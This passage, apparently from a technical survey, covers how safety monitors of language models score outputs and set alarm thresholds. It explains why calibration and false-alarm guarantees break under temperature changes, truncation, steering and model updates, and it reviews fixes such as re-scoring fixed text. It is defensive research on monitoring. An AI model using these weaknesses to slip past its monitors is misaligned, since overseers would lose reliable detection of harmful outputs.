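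*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It compares GuardReasoner-VL, a 3B reasoning classifier for text and images, with Na's own 2B ResponseGuard, which computes a harm probability in one pass without generating text. Almost all (99.8%) of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when Na limited false positives to 1%.

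A threshold can't separate these scores, just as it can't separate the ties that top-p can create. If 5% of harmless texts score exactly 1, a threshold either flags all of them, giving a false-positive rate of at least 5%, or flags no texts at all, giving a rate of zero.

ResponseGuard's scores spread over the whole range. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. Its low-confidence answers were also wrong more often. Excluding the least confident half of the cases reduced the error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

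The comparison does not show that reasoning alone caused the difference, because the two classifiers have different base models and training objectives. ResponseGuard's formula also limits its log-odds to between −10 and 10, so its score cannot exceed about 0.99995. *Reasoning's Razor* provides better evidence about the cause, because its eight models without special training used the same weights in both modes.

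Rounding may account for some of the ties. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a number format that rounds any probability above about 0.998 to 1. If the software also computed the probabilities in that format, scores of 0.9985 and 0.99999 would both become 1. A monitor can avoid this by recording the log-odds at higher precision. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) does so for a yes-or-no checker used with long-running agents, because the log-odds still distinguish close scores after the normalized probability has reached 1. Even so, two of its three model families gave scores too close to 0 or 1 for a tuned threshold to work, and the paper used the more probable label instead.

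Using log-odds also cannot correct a confident mistake. *Reasoning's Razor* plotted log-odds for QwQ-32B and found that reasoning made them more extreme for both safe and unsafe texts, which put more of the safe texts above the strict threshold.

Averaging the scores from several chains, as in the formula for $P_{\text{run}}$, would reflect the classifier's uncertainty only where the chains disagree. In Na's test, two chains for the same input gave different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. If all the disagreements on text came from inputs whose chains split evenly, 5% of text inputs would be split. The other 95% would keep their extreme scores, despite taking several times as much compute.

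### Combining the two modes

Averaging the reasoning score with the direct score works better. If the reasoning score is 1 (unsafe) and the direct score is $p$, the average is $(1+p)/2$. If the reasoning score is 0, the average is $p/2$. The reasoning score thus sorts the texts into two groups, and the direct score ranks them within each group. A threshold of 0.9 on the average flags only texts with a reasoning score of 1 and a direct score of at least 0.8.

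Real scores are not perfectly binary, but the results are similar. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 79.2%, above either mode alone. The benefit was smaller on the safety task, where averaging gave slightly better recall than direct answers for three of the five standard models and slightly worse recall for the other two. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, averaging had a recall of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for direct answers and 24.1% for reasoning, but it had the highest accuracy of the three, at 82.2%.

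Changing the prompt recovers part of the loss. When the researchers told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct answers still did better. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked less well. The stated numbers ranked texts much as the token probabilities did, but they took so few distinct values that recall at 1% was zero on several test sets.

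### Poor calibration before any setting changes

Safety classifiers were overconfident before reasoning modes became common. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers on twelve benchmarks, using the two-label score. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several classifiers, including WildGuard, assigned over 90% confidence to their chosen label for most prompts in one set.

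A classifier could make accurate decisions and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Replacing the monitored model can therefore change what a verdict score means, even if the classifier stays the same.

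Newer classifiers have the same problem. Of the thirteen that Lek and colleagues tested, a small Granite Guardian model had the highest average calibration error, at 25.8%. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest. Its error was also lower than that of any classifier in the 2024 study, but the two studies used different test sets, so comparing them doesn't show whether calibration has improved. The error also varied between test sets for the same classifier. Qwen3Guard 8B had an error of 3.2% on XSTest responses and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation set.

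LLaDA-Guard is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To score a text, it hides parts of it and computes the log-probability of the hidden words twice, once with the text labeled unsafe and once with it labeled safe. The score is the first log-probability minus the second. Every hidden word contributes to this score, whereas an ordinary verdict score depends on a single label token.

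The researchers also showed each classifier the prompts a tenth at a time. Ordinary classifiers often jumped from a low score to near certainty when an alarming phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. None of these classifiers wrote a chain of thought, so reasoning is only one cause of extreme scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, reasoning strengthened an existing tendency toward them.

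### When better decisions at the default threshold are enough

The case for having a classifier reason before it answers is that it decides correctly more often, and that an operator who needs only the decision has no use for intermediate scores. A chain of reasoning can make a difficult judgment easier to compute, though it adds no information about the text because the classifier writes it from the text alone.

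The evidence that reasoning improves a classifier's decisions is mixed. In the table above, the fine-tuned classifier gained 3.7 points of accuracy, but most of the larger general models gained less than 3. Na trained the same Llama-3.2-1B model with and without written reasoning, using the same 127,465 examples and three random seeds. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. In the ResponseGuard study, the reasoning classifier was slightly worse on responses (76.6 against 77.3) and better on prompts (78.7 against 75.9), with most of that lead coming from images. Reasoning helped more with checking answers against documents, where the smaller fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.0%.

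Where reasoning does improve the decisions, the default threshold is good enough for jobs with roughly as many bad cases as good ones, such as labelling a test set or grading the results of simulated attacks. It also suits a second check on cases that another monitor has already flagged. It is a poor choice for screening all traffic, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones.

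The opening example had 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests a day. At the fine-tuned classifier's benchmark rates, reasoning with a threshold of 0.5 would catch 77 harmful requests among about 15,400 alarms. Direct answers at a 1% false-positive rate would catch 40 among 1,040. If reasoning then rechecked only those 1,040, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 31 harmful requests and 153 harmless ones would still be flagged. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because both checks judge the same text and the flagged cases are the confusing ones, so the second check would probably remove fewer false alarms. Na recommends a similar arrangement, with a direct classifier on every response and reasoning only for uncertain cases.

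Some classifiers choose when to reason. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains one with a reward of 1.5 when reasoning turns a wrong verdict into a right one and a penalty of 1.25 when it turns a right one into a wrong one. The training signal does not use the classifier's confidence, which is nearly constant once the label probabilities are extreme. A monitor that applied one threshold to such a classifier would mix direct scores with scores read after reasoning, so it would need to log which mode produced each score and count false alarms separately for each mode.

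## Should a monitor read the distribution before or after the intervention?

The answer depends on what the operator wants the score to measure. The distribution before an intervention (such as a new temperature, a logit edit or a steering vector) is the better measure of the model's uncertainty. The likelihood that the deployed system will produce harm depends on the distribution after the intervention, both at the current step and at every later one. The operator needs both distributions to measure how much the intervention has changed the model's choice.

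### The case for raw probabilities

Sampler settings cannot change the raw score of a fixed text, so a service that lets each customer choose a temperature can score every answer on one scale. If it used processed scores, it would need a separate threshold for each combination of temperature, truncation and penalties.

Raw probabilities also keep evidence that truncation removes. Suppose a model gives a raw probability of 0.90 to a token that starts a refusal and 0.10 to one that starts a harmful answer. With top-p at 0.8, the sampler discards the second token, and the processed probability of refusing becomes 1. A monitor that reads processed values can't distinguish this request from one that the model would have refused without truncation. A monitor that reads raw values can detect the 10% chance of starting a harmful answer that only the truncation setting prevents.

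Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured this hidden probability for 100 harmful requests. For each request, they built a tree of the most probable continuations, used a judge model to label the end of every branch, and added up the probabilities of the harmful branches. None of their four models answered harmfully when it always chose the most probable token, so processed values under that rule would have given a risk of zero for all of them. But the measured probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models.

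The true figures could be higher, because the tree leaves out improbable branches and Kapoor and colleagues count the probability of those branches as unknown. Even if the tree keeps 90% of the probability at each step, it may cover only 35% of the total after ten steps.

An operator who stores full raw distributions can also use the temperature formula from the third section to work out later what other settings would have done. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a similar calculation for top-k, which uses the logits from a single pass to get a passage's probability under any value of $k$.

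Raw probabilities are not necessarily well calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, fitted a temperature before they used Gemma's probabilities as confidence. A monitor can apply a temperature of its own in this way, as long as it stays separate from the sampler's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, do this for a verdict score. They ask a language model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 9, and compute the average grade from the logits of the ten digits:

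$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,\frac{e^{z_d/\rho}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j/\rho}},$$

where $z_d$ is the logit of digit $d$ and $\rho$ is the monitor's temperature. A second prompt asks how benign the request is, and the final score combines the two grades. The watched model's temperature has no effect on this score, even if the same model does the grading. Changing $\rho$ does affect it. If only the digits 2 and 8 have any noticeable probability and the logit of 2 is higher by 1, the average grade is 3.6 when $\rho$ is 1 and 2.7 when $\rho$ is 0.5.

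A raw score keeps its scale when the temperature changes, but the alarm rate can still change because temperature affects which texts the model writes. Steering also changes the raw score itself, so getting an unsteered score requires a second pass through the model. The larger problem for a harm monitor is that the same raw score can correspond to very different risks.

### One raw score, three harm rates

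In the same example, the model chooses between a refusing token (0.90) and a complying token (0.10). If this one token determines the whole answer and there is no truncation, the harm rate equals the processed probability of the complying token.

| Temperature | Raw probability of complying | Processed probability | Harmful answers per 10,000 such requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 122 |
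| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1,877 |

The harm rate at a temperature of 1.5 is about 15 times the rate at 0.5, but the raw score is 0.10 throughout. If the operator wants an alarm whenever the chance of harm is at least 5%, the raw threshold has to be 0.19 at 0.5, 0.05 at 1.0 and 0.012 at 1.5. A threshold of 0.05 on the processed probability works at all three temperatures.

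Truncation can make the harm rate jump as temperature rises. If the sampler applies temperature first and then top-p at 0.8, it discards the complying token at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, because the refusing token alone has a probability above 0.8. At 2.0, the probability of refusing falls to 0.75, so the sampler keeps both tokens and the harm rate goes from zero to 25%.

The chance of harm therefore depends on both the model and its sampling procedure. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines the chance that an unfinished answer will end safely under a particular policy (a rule for choosing tokens), and uses a separate symbol for the chance under a changed policy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also treats the risk that a model reproduces memorized text as dependent on the sampling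 procedure. If the model always picks the most probable token, the probability that it produces a given passage is either 1 or 0.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also defines harm over the sampling process. In one of its tests, a model produced no harmful answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Four cases are too few to estimate how much the rate changed, but testing only at 0.7 would have found no harm.

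A processed reading is limited mainly because it describes only the next token. Most answers do not depend on a single token, and a model can start with a polite preamble and become harmful later. Estimating the risk of an unfinished answer requires predicting the text still to come.

### Whether real harm rates follow the formula

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They first recorded which prompts each model refused when it always chose the most probable token, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at higher temperatures. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the answers to the refused prompts were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

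On JailbreakBench, Llama-3.1-8B preserved 99.7% of its refusals at a temperature of 1.0, 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2.0. If every prompt had one deciding token with the same raw probability, the figure at 1.0 would imply about 98.0% at 1.5 and 94.9% at 2.0. The formula gives roughly the right scale for this model, but the match is loose because prompts differ, the experiment used truncation, and garbled answers counted as lost refusals. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not every lost refusal was harmful.

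In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found no rise in harm at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose label varied between seeds rose from 7.8% at a temperature of zero to 19.4% at 1.0, but full compliance was lowest at 1.0, at 3.0%.

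Larsen suggests that answers at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so less useful to someone with harmful intentions. Another possible explanation comes from the one-token formula, in which raising the temperature makes compliance more likely only where its probability is below one half. If a model complies with a request 80% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, it would comply 94% of the time at 0.5 and always at zero. A set of prompts with many such requests can produce less harm as the temperature rises, even while other prompts become riskier. The results don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that an operator can't predict the overall harm rate from temperature alone.

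### ProbGuard: predicting how an answer will end

Huang and colleagues' ProbGuard, introduced in the first section, tries to predict the text still to come. It defines the risk after $k$ tokens as

$$C_k = P\left(J(R) = 1 \mid x, S_k\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $S_k$ the state of the unfinished answer, $R$ the full response that will follow, and $J(R)$ equals 1 if a judge finds that response unsafe. An opening such as "Sure, here is" can be high-risk under this definition even though it contains nothing harmful.

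Huang and colleagues trained the monitor as follows:

1. The watched model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer.
2. From that point, it writes 16 separate continuations of up to 512 tokens, at a temperature of 1.0.
3. A judge model labels each response, and the unsafe share becomes the training target. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25.
4. For each token already written, the monitor takes the 50 most probable candidates and rescales their probabilities to sum to one: $\bar p_j = p_j / \sum_{\ell=1}^{50} p_\ell$.
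5. It converts each candidate into a vector that represents its text, and averages the 50 vectors using those probabilities as weights.
6. It learns to predict the unsafe share from the prompt and the sequence of averaged vectors.

In use, the monitor needs only the prompt and the candidates' probabilities, so it does not have to generate continuations. The table lists the monitor's Brier score and then its expected calibration error, both measured after ten tokens. Each column covers a set of 1,000 test prompts.

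| Watched model | PKU | WildGuard | SEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 / 0.025 | 0.022 / 0.026 | 0.056 / 0.054 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.023 / 0.028 | 0.033 / 0.047 | 0.069 / 0.099 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.004 / 0.007 | 0.012 / 0.013 | 0.027 / 0.035 |

Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard reduced the average Brier score by 80% and the average calibration error by 72% compared with the best alternative. It came first on every measure except the calibration error for Llama3 on SEval, where ShieldHead came first with 0.094. On Qwen3-8B with the PKU prompts, the best of 13 other methods had a Brier score of 0.115 and a calibration error of 0.098.

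These Brier scores compare the prediction with the share of 16 samples, so they are not comparable with the usual Brier scores, which compare it with a single outcome of 0 or 1. If an answer's true risk is 0.5, a perfect prediction has an expected Brier score of 0.25 against single outcomes but only about 0.016 against the 16-sample share.

The targets are also noisy. If none of the 16 continuations is unsafe, the true risk could still be as high as 21%, based on the exact 95% confidence interval that Nazeri and colleagues use. When Huang and colleagues compared targets from 16 and 128 continuations, the typical difference was 0.07, and 3.6% of the cases switched between safe and unsafe. The judge also makes errors. On PKU, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses, so an answer with no real risk could get a target of about 0.06.

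Another comparison suggests that the token probabilities contribute only a small part of the improvement. Huang and colleagues trained a version with the same targets that used only the tokens the model had written. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, its Brier score was 0.016, close to ProbGuard's 0.014 and far better than the best alternative's 0.115. Across the three watched models, using the probabilities improved the Brier score by 11% to 22% but worsened the calibration error for two of them. Most of the advantage over other methods therefore seems to come from training on the future risk, which the other methods were not designed to predict.

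### Why ProbGuard's calibration belongs to one temperature

ProbGuard predicts the risk at a temperature of 1.0. Huang and colleagues varied the length of the opening, the number of continuations, the size of the monitor and the form of its input, but not the temperature.

At a temperature of 1.0 with no truncation, raw and processed probabilities are identical, so either can be used. At any other temperature, an operator would have to choose, and neither choice would make the predictions of a monitor trained at 1.0 correct. Suppose the model can turn to a harmful answer at two points in a response, each with a raw probability of 0.10. An ideal monitor trained at 1.0 makes its prediction at the first point. It reads the first probability from its input and uses 0.10 for the second, because that was the rate in training.

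| Temperature in use | True risk | Prediction from raw input | Prediction from processed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Reading the distribution after temperature is applied moves the monitor's prediction in the right direction but not far enough, because that distribution reflects the new temperature's effect on the current step but not on the later one. A real monitor could do worse, since it would not have been trained on distributions reshaped by temperature. An operator would have to sample continuations under the new configuration to get correct targets for it.

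Other forecasting monitors also depend on the sampling distribution. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, which predicts the expected harmfulness of an answer over a specified distribution of continuations. If the deployed system samples from a different distribution, the prediction doesn't apply to that system.

Monitors that read internal activations have the same problem. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a probe on the model's activations scored 500 partial answers that had been safe so far. Partial answers with higher scores tended to have a larger unsafe share among eight sampled continuations. But temperature does not affect the activations for a given partial answer, so the probe's score would not change even if the unsafe share did.

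### "Before and After Temperature"

*Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) analyses the token distributions before and after temperature scaling. Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 creative prompts, such as story openings, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At each step, the researchers saved the 100 highest logits before sampling, or the 200 highest at a temperature of 1.5. From these, they calculated the raw distribution $p$ and the tempered distribution $q$, rescaling each to sum to one over the saved tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity, with instructions to penalize incoherence.

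The researchers tested how well each feature of the distributions predicted that ranking, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly.

| Feature | Distribution used | Correlation with the judges' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens that hold 90% of the probability | raw | 0.918 |
| Number of tokens that hold 95% of the probability | processed | 0.917 |
| Change in the number that hold 90% | both | 0.917 |
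| KL divergence | both | 0.778 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | both | 0.767 |
| Best of four standard measures, such as entropy | – | 0.753 |

Parupudi and colleagues attribute the result to comparing the two distributions, but their best feature uses only the raw distribution. The two divergences, which measure the gap between the distributions directly, barely beat the standard measures. Judged against a ranking by three human raters, KL divergence did worse than the best standard measure (0.698 versus 0.760).

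The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-4o ranked the answer generated at temperature 1.5 last for 499 of the 500 prompts, and Gemini did for all 500. A feature that only distinguished that answer from the other two would have a correlation of 0.87 with any such ranking without ties, and of 1 where the judges tied the other two. The best feature did little more than this, since its average was the same at 0.3 and 0.8. An operator who already knows the temperature would learn almost nothing from it.

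The raw distribution was enough to identify the answers written at a temperature of 1.5, probably because their text was already garbled. At that temperature, the sampler often picks improbable tokens, which become part of the context, and the model's raw predictions are spread widely when the context is garbled. This supports using raw readings to detect garbled text, though the study measured creativity and not harm.

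Saving only the top tokens can limit what a monitor learns from reading both distributions. At temperature 1.5, 88% of the sampled tokens were outside the 200 with the highest logits, compared with 0.09% outside the top 100 at 0.8. The saved tokens therefore covered only a small part of the processed distribution at 1.5, and the figures for $q$ describe that part after rescaling. A monitor could reconstruct even less from the 20 tokens that a commercial interface may return. ProbGuard's 50 candidates would have the same weakness if they came from processed values at high temperatures.

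### Measuring the gap between the two distributions

A monitor with both distributions could also use the gap between them as a score. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes two measures for auditing whether a deployed model differs from a reference version. Written for the processed distribution $q$ and the raw distribution $p$, they are the KL divergence and the total variation distance:

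$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(q,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |q(v)-p(v)|.$$

Both are zero when the distributions are identical. Total variation is the amount of probability that the intervention moves from some tokens to others.

Neither measure shows whether the change is for better or worse. In the refusal example, the two temperatures move the same amount of probability in opposite directions.

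| Temperature | Chance of harm | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.088 | 0.035 |

An alarm set at a KL divergence of 0.05 would go off at a temperature of 0.5, which nearly eliminates the harm, but not at 1.5, which nearly doubles it. A signed measure, such as the change in the log-odds of complying, would distinguish the two cases, because the log-odds fall by 2.2 at 0.5 and rise by 0.7 at 1.5. But this measure requires a list of the tokens that begin a refusal or a harmful answer, which is simple to make for a classifier with two labels and difficult for free text.

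If temperature is the only intervention, the gap also adds no new evidence about the text, because it can be calculated from the raw distribution and the temperature. The gap is more useful when the intervention depends on something else, such as a watermark's secret key, a second model's scores or a steering vector. It could also expose a faulty logit edit. If someone banned the refusal token in the example, total variation would be 0.90 and the KL divergence 2.3, both far larger than at either temperature.

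A monitor also has to combine the gaps from many steps. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares a model's predictions with and without a change to its activations, on the same fixed text. It records the average and the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that compares each distribution with their midpoint. The largest value matters for safety because a single token can determine whether a model refuses. If an intervention causes a divergence of 0.6 at one step of a 200-token answer and none elsewhere, the average is only 0.003.

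Comparing the distributions before and after the intervention takes little computation for sampler settings and logit edits, because one pass through the model produces both. Steering requires a second pass, which adds computation. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and two bytes per value, storing one full distribution at every step of a 500-token answer takes about 131 megabytes. A server that calculates the difference between the distributions itself can store one number per step instead. An outside auditor may have no probabilities to compare, since many commercial services return only text, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* points out.

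Howard and colleagues come closest to combining the two kinds of reading in practice, though their method controls generation and does not raise alarms. Before sampling at a high temperature, the server generates a few tokens by always choosing the most probable one. If they match a known refusal opening, it continues in the same way and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples normally. At a temperature of 2.0, the method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts that the model did not refuse. It offers no protection when the model's most probable answer is already harmful, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones.

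None of these studies set an alarm threshold on the gap between raw and processed distributions and counted the false alarms. A large gap shows that an intervention had a strong effect, but the answer may still be harmless. The gap also depends on the configuration. The KL divergence is zero at a temperature of 1.0 and grows as the temperature rises or falls from there, so with a fixed threshold, a routine change from 1.0 to 0.7 could set off alarms on harmless answers.

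## How can an operator detect a change and restore the alarm rate?

The operator uses a sample of past cases to set a monitor's threshold, whichever distribution the monitor reads. The alarm rate stays on target only while new cases produce scores like those in the sample.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Risk control is a family of methods for choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below a limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that check a text while the model is still writing. At each step (a token, a line of reasoning or a turn of conversation), the monitor gets a score $s_t$ that is high when the text looks safe. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The false-alarm risk is the chance that this happens anywhere in a safe text:

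$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{some } s_t < \lambda \mid \text{the text is safe}).$$

To set $\lambda$, the operator runs the monitor on $n$ safe texts and counts the number $k$ that trigger an alarm. Conformal risk control, the simpler of their two procedures, picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on false alarms. With 1,000 safe texts and a limit of 1%, it allows nine false alarms, because 10/1,001 is just under 1% and 11/1,001 is over.

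The extra 1 stands for the next safe text. If that text resembles the others, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags the text only if that score is among the lowest $k+1$, which has probability $(k+1)/(n+1)$.

This argument requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. It does not require the scores to be calibrated probabilities or the monitor to be accurate.

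The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so one unlucky sample can still give too many false alarms. The second procedure limits the rate with a chosen confidence, which requires a stricter threshold. Under the exact bound in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 1% can use a threshold that gives no more than four false alarms in 1,000 safe cases. Setting any threshold for that limit at the same confidence requires at least 299 safe cases. The cases must be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. One of the paper's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the method set no threshold.

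Neither procedure guarantees that the monitor catches anything. Schirmer and colleagues tested two scores on Mistral-7B's solutions to mathematics problems. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. The lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no computation, caught about half.

### Which changes break the guarantee

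A classifier that reads only the user's request keeps its guarantee when the watched model's temperature, steering or reasoning mode changes, because none of these settings affects its input. In other cases, a change can break the guarantee in either of the two ways described in the first section, by altering the text that the monitor scores or the score it computes for a given text.

When the guarantee is lost, the old sample no longer limits the alarm rate, although the rate may not have moved. In the two-label case, an operator who knows the old and new temperatures can convert the threshold exactly, as described in the section on temperature, but most changes have no such formula.

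A setting that makes answers longer could raise the false alarm rate without changing the score of a typical step, so the change is easy to overlook. The rule raises an alarm if any step crosses the threshold, and a longer text has more steps that could cross it. If each step of a safe text has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step text has about a 1% chance of triggering one and a thirty-step text has about a 3% chance.

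Exchangeability can also fail when the configuration stays the same. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a test of agents that used tools, in which a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms on one group of tasks produced 18.7% on another. If the scores from both groups had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%.

### A frozen threshold after a model update

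In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognize harmful prompts from a model's activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a related release and kept the same probes and thresholds. As noted in earlier sections, tests of this kind are missing for temperature and steering. The study is only an analogy here, because it covers activation probes and weight updates instead of token probabilities and inference settings.

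In the worst of 18 main cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The same probe's AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main cases.

The rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases. In one case it fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator might mistake that change for an improvement, because what they would see is a shorter review queue.

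The 15% figure comes from replacing base Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version while feeding both models raw prompts, and it is not typical of routine updates. Eight of the ten increases come from the nine cases that started from a base model and used raw prompts. In the other nine cases, mostly updates of models that already followed instructions, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

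Changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the movement. Shire and Kim used this to build a check that needs no new labels. The operator scores a stored set of harmless prompts with the old and new models and computes

$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those of the new ones. $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, so $G$ estimates the factor by which the false-positive rate has changed. The check warns the operator when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

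Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives a rate of 1%. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is only 1.53 standard deviations above the new mean. The estimated rate is 6.4%, and $G$ is about 6.4.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and model layer. It flagged 91.8% of those where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the rest. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold did about as well (93.6% and 88.6%). Counting is also safer for a reasoning classifier whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, because a normal curve fits such scores badly.

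To restore the alarm rate, an operator can run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the top 1% of their new scores. In the nine tested cases that started from base models, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

The reset depends on which prompts the operator stores. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, because those ten used up the 1% allowance. Resetting on live traffic has a similar weakness. When they kept the threshold at the same rank among live prompts and the harmful share of that traffic grew from 1% to 5%, recall fell to 20–23% on one of the two datasets.

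The stored prompts should also resemble the harmless requests the service receives. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.2 on ordinary harmless prompts but by a factor of 2.2 on XSTest's safe but alarming-looking prompts.

### Why a check on AUROC can miss the failure

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested probes for four tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts or personal data, on two open models. Quantization lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a loss that large in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning an already quantized model did so in 54%.

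Neither criterion involves a threshold, so neither would detect a uniform shift in scores like the one in the first section's six-case example. Shire and Kim applied these criteria to their 18 main cases and found no failures. Across the 156 combinations, a rule based on the criteria flagged only 1.9% of the ones where the alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

The quantization result is therefore good evidence that the probes still rank cases well, but not that an old threshold still gives the intended alarm rate. The paper also reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which assumes that the operator finds the threshold that gives this rate on the updated model. It does not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

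A repair can restore a probe's ranking without restoring its false-positive rate. In the paper, a linear map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, fitted on unlabelled prompts, repaired the AUROC of all 111 probes that needed it. When Shire and Kim tried one version of this repair, ranking stayed good, but the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 18 main cases.

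### Re-scoring fixed text

A cheaper warning comes from sending the same text to the server repeatedly and comparing the returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. They repeat this several times, average the log-probability of each returned token, and compare the averages with earlier ones:

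$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens returned. To find out how large $S$ gets by chance, they shuffle the old and new samples and recompute it many times.

In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. More than four months of monitoring 189 commercial endpoints found 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers contacted confirmed one. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software, but either is a reason for a monitor's owner to retest.

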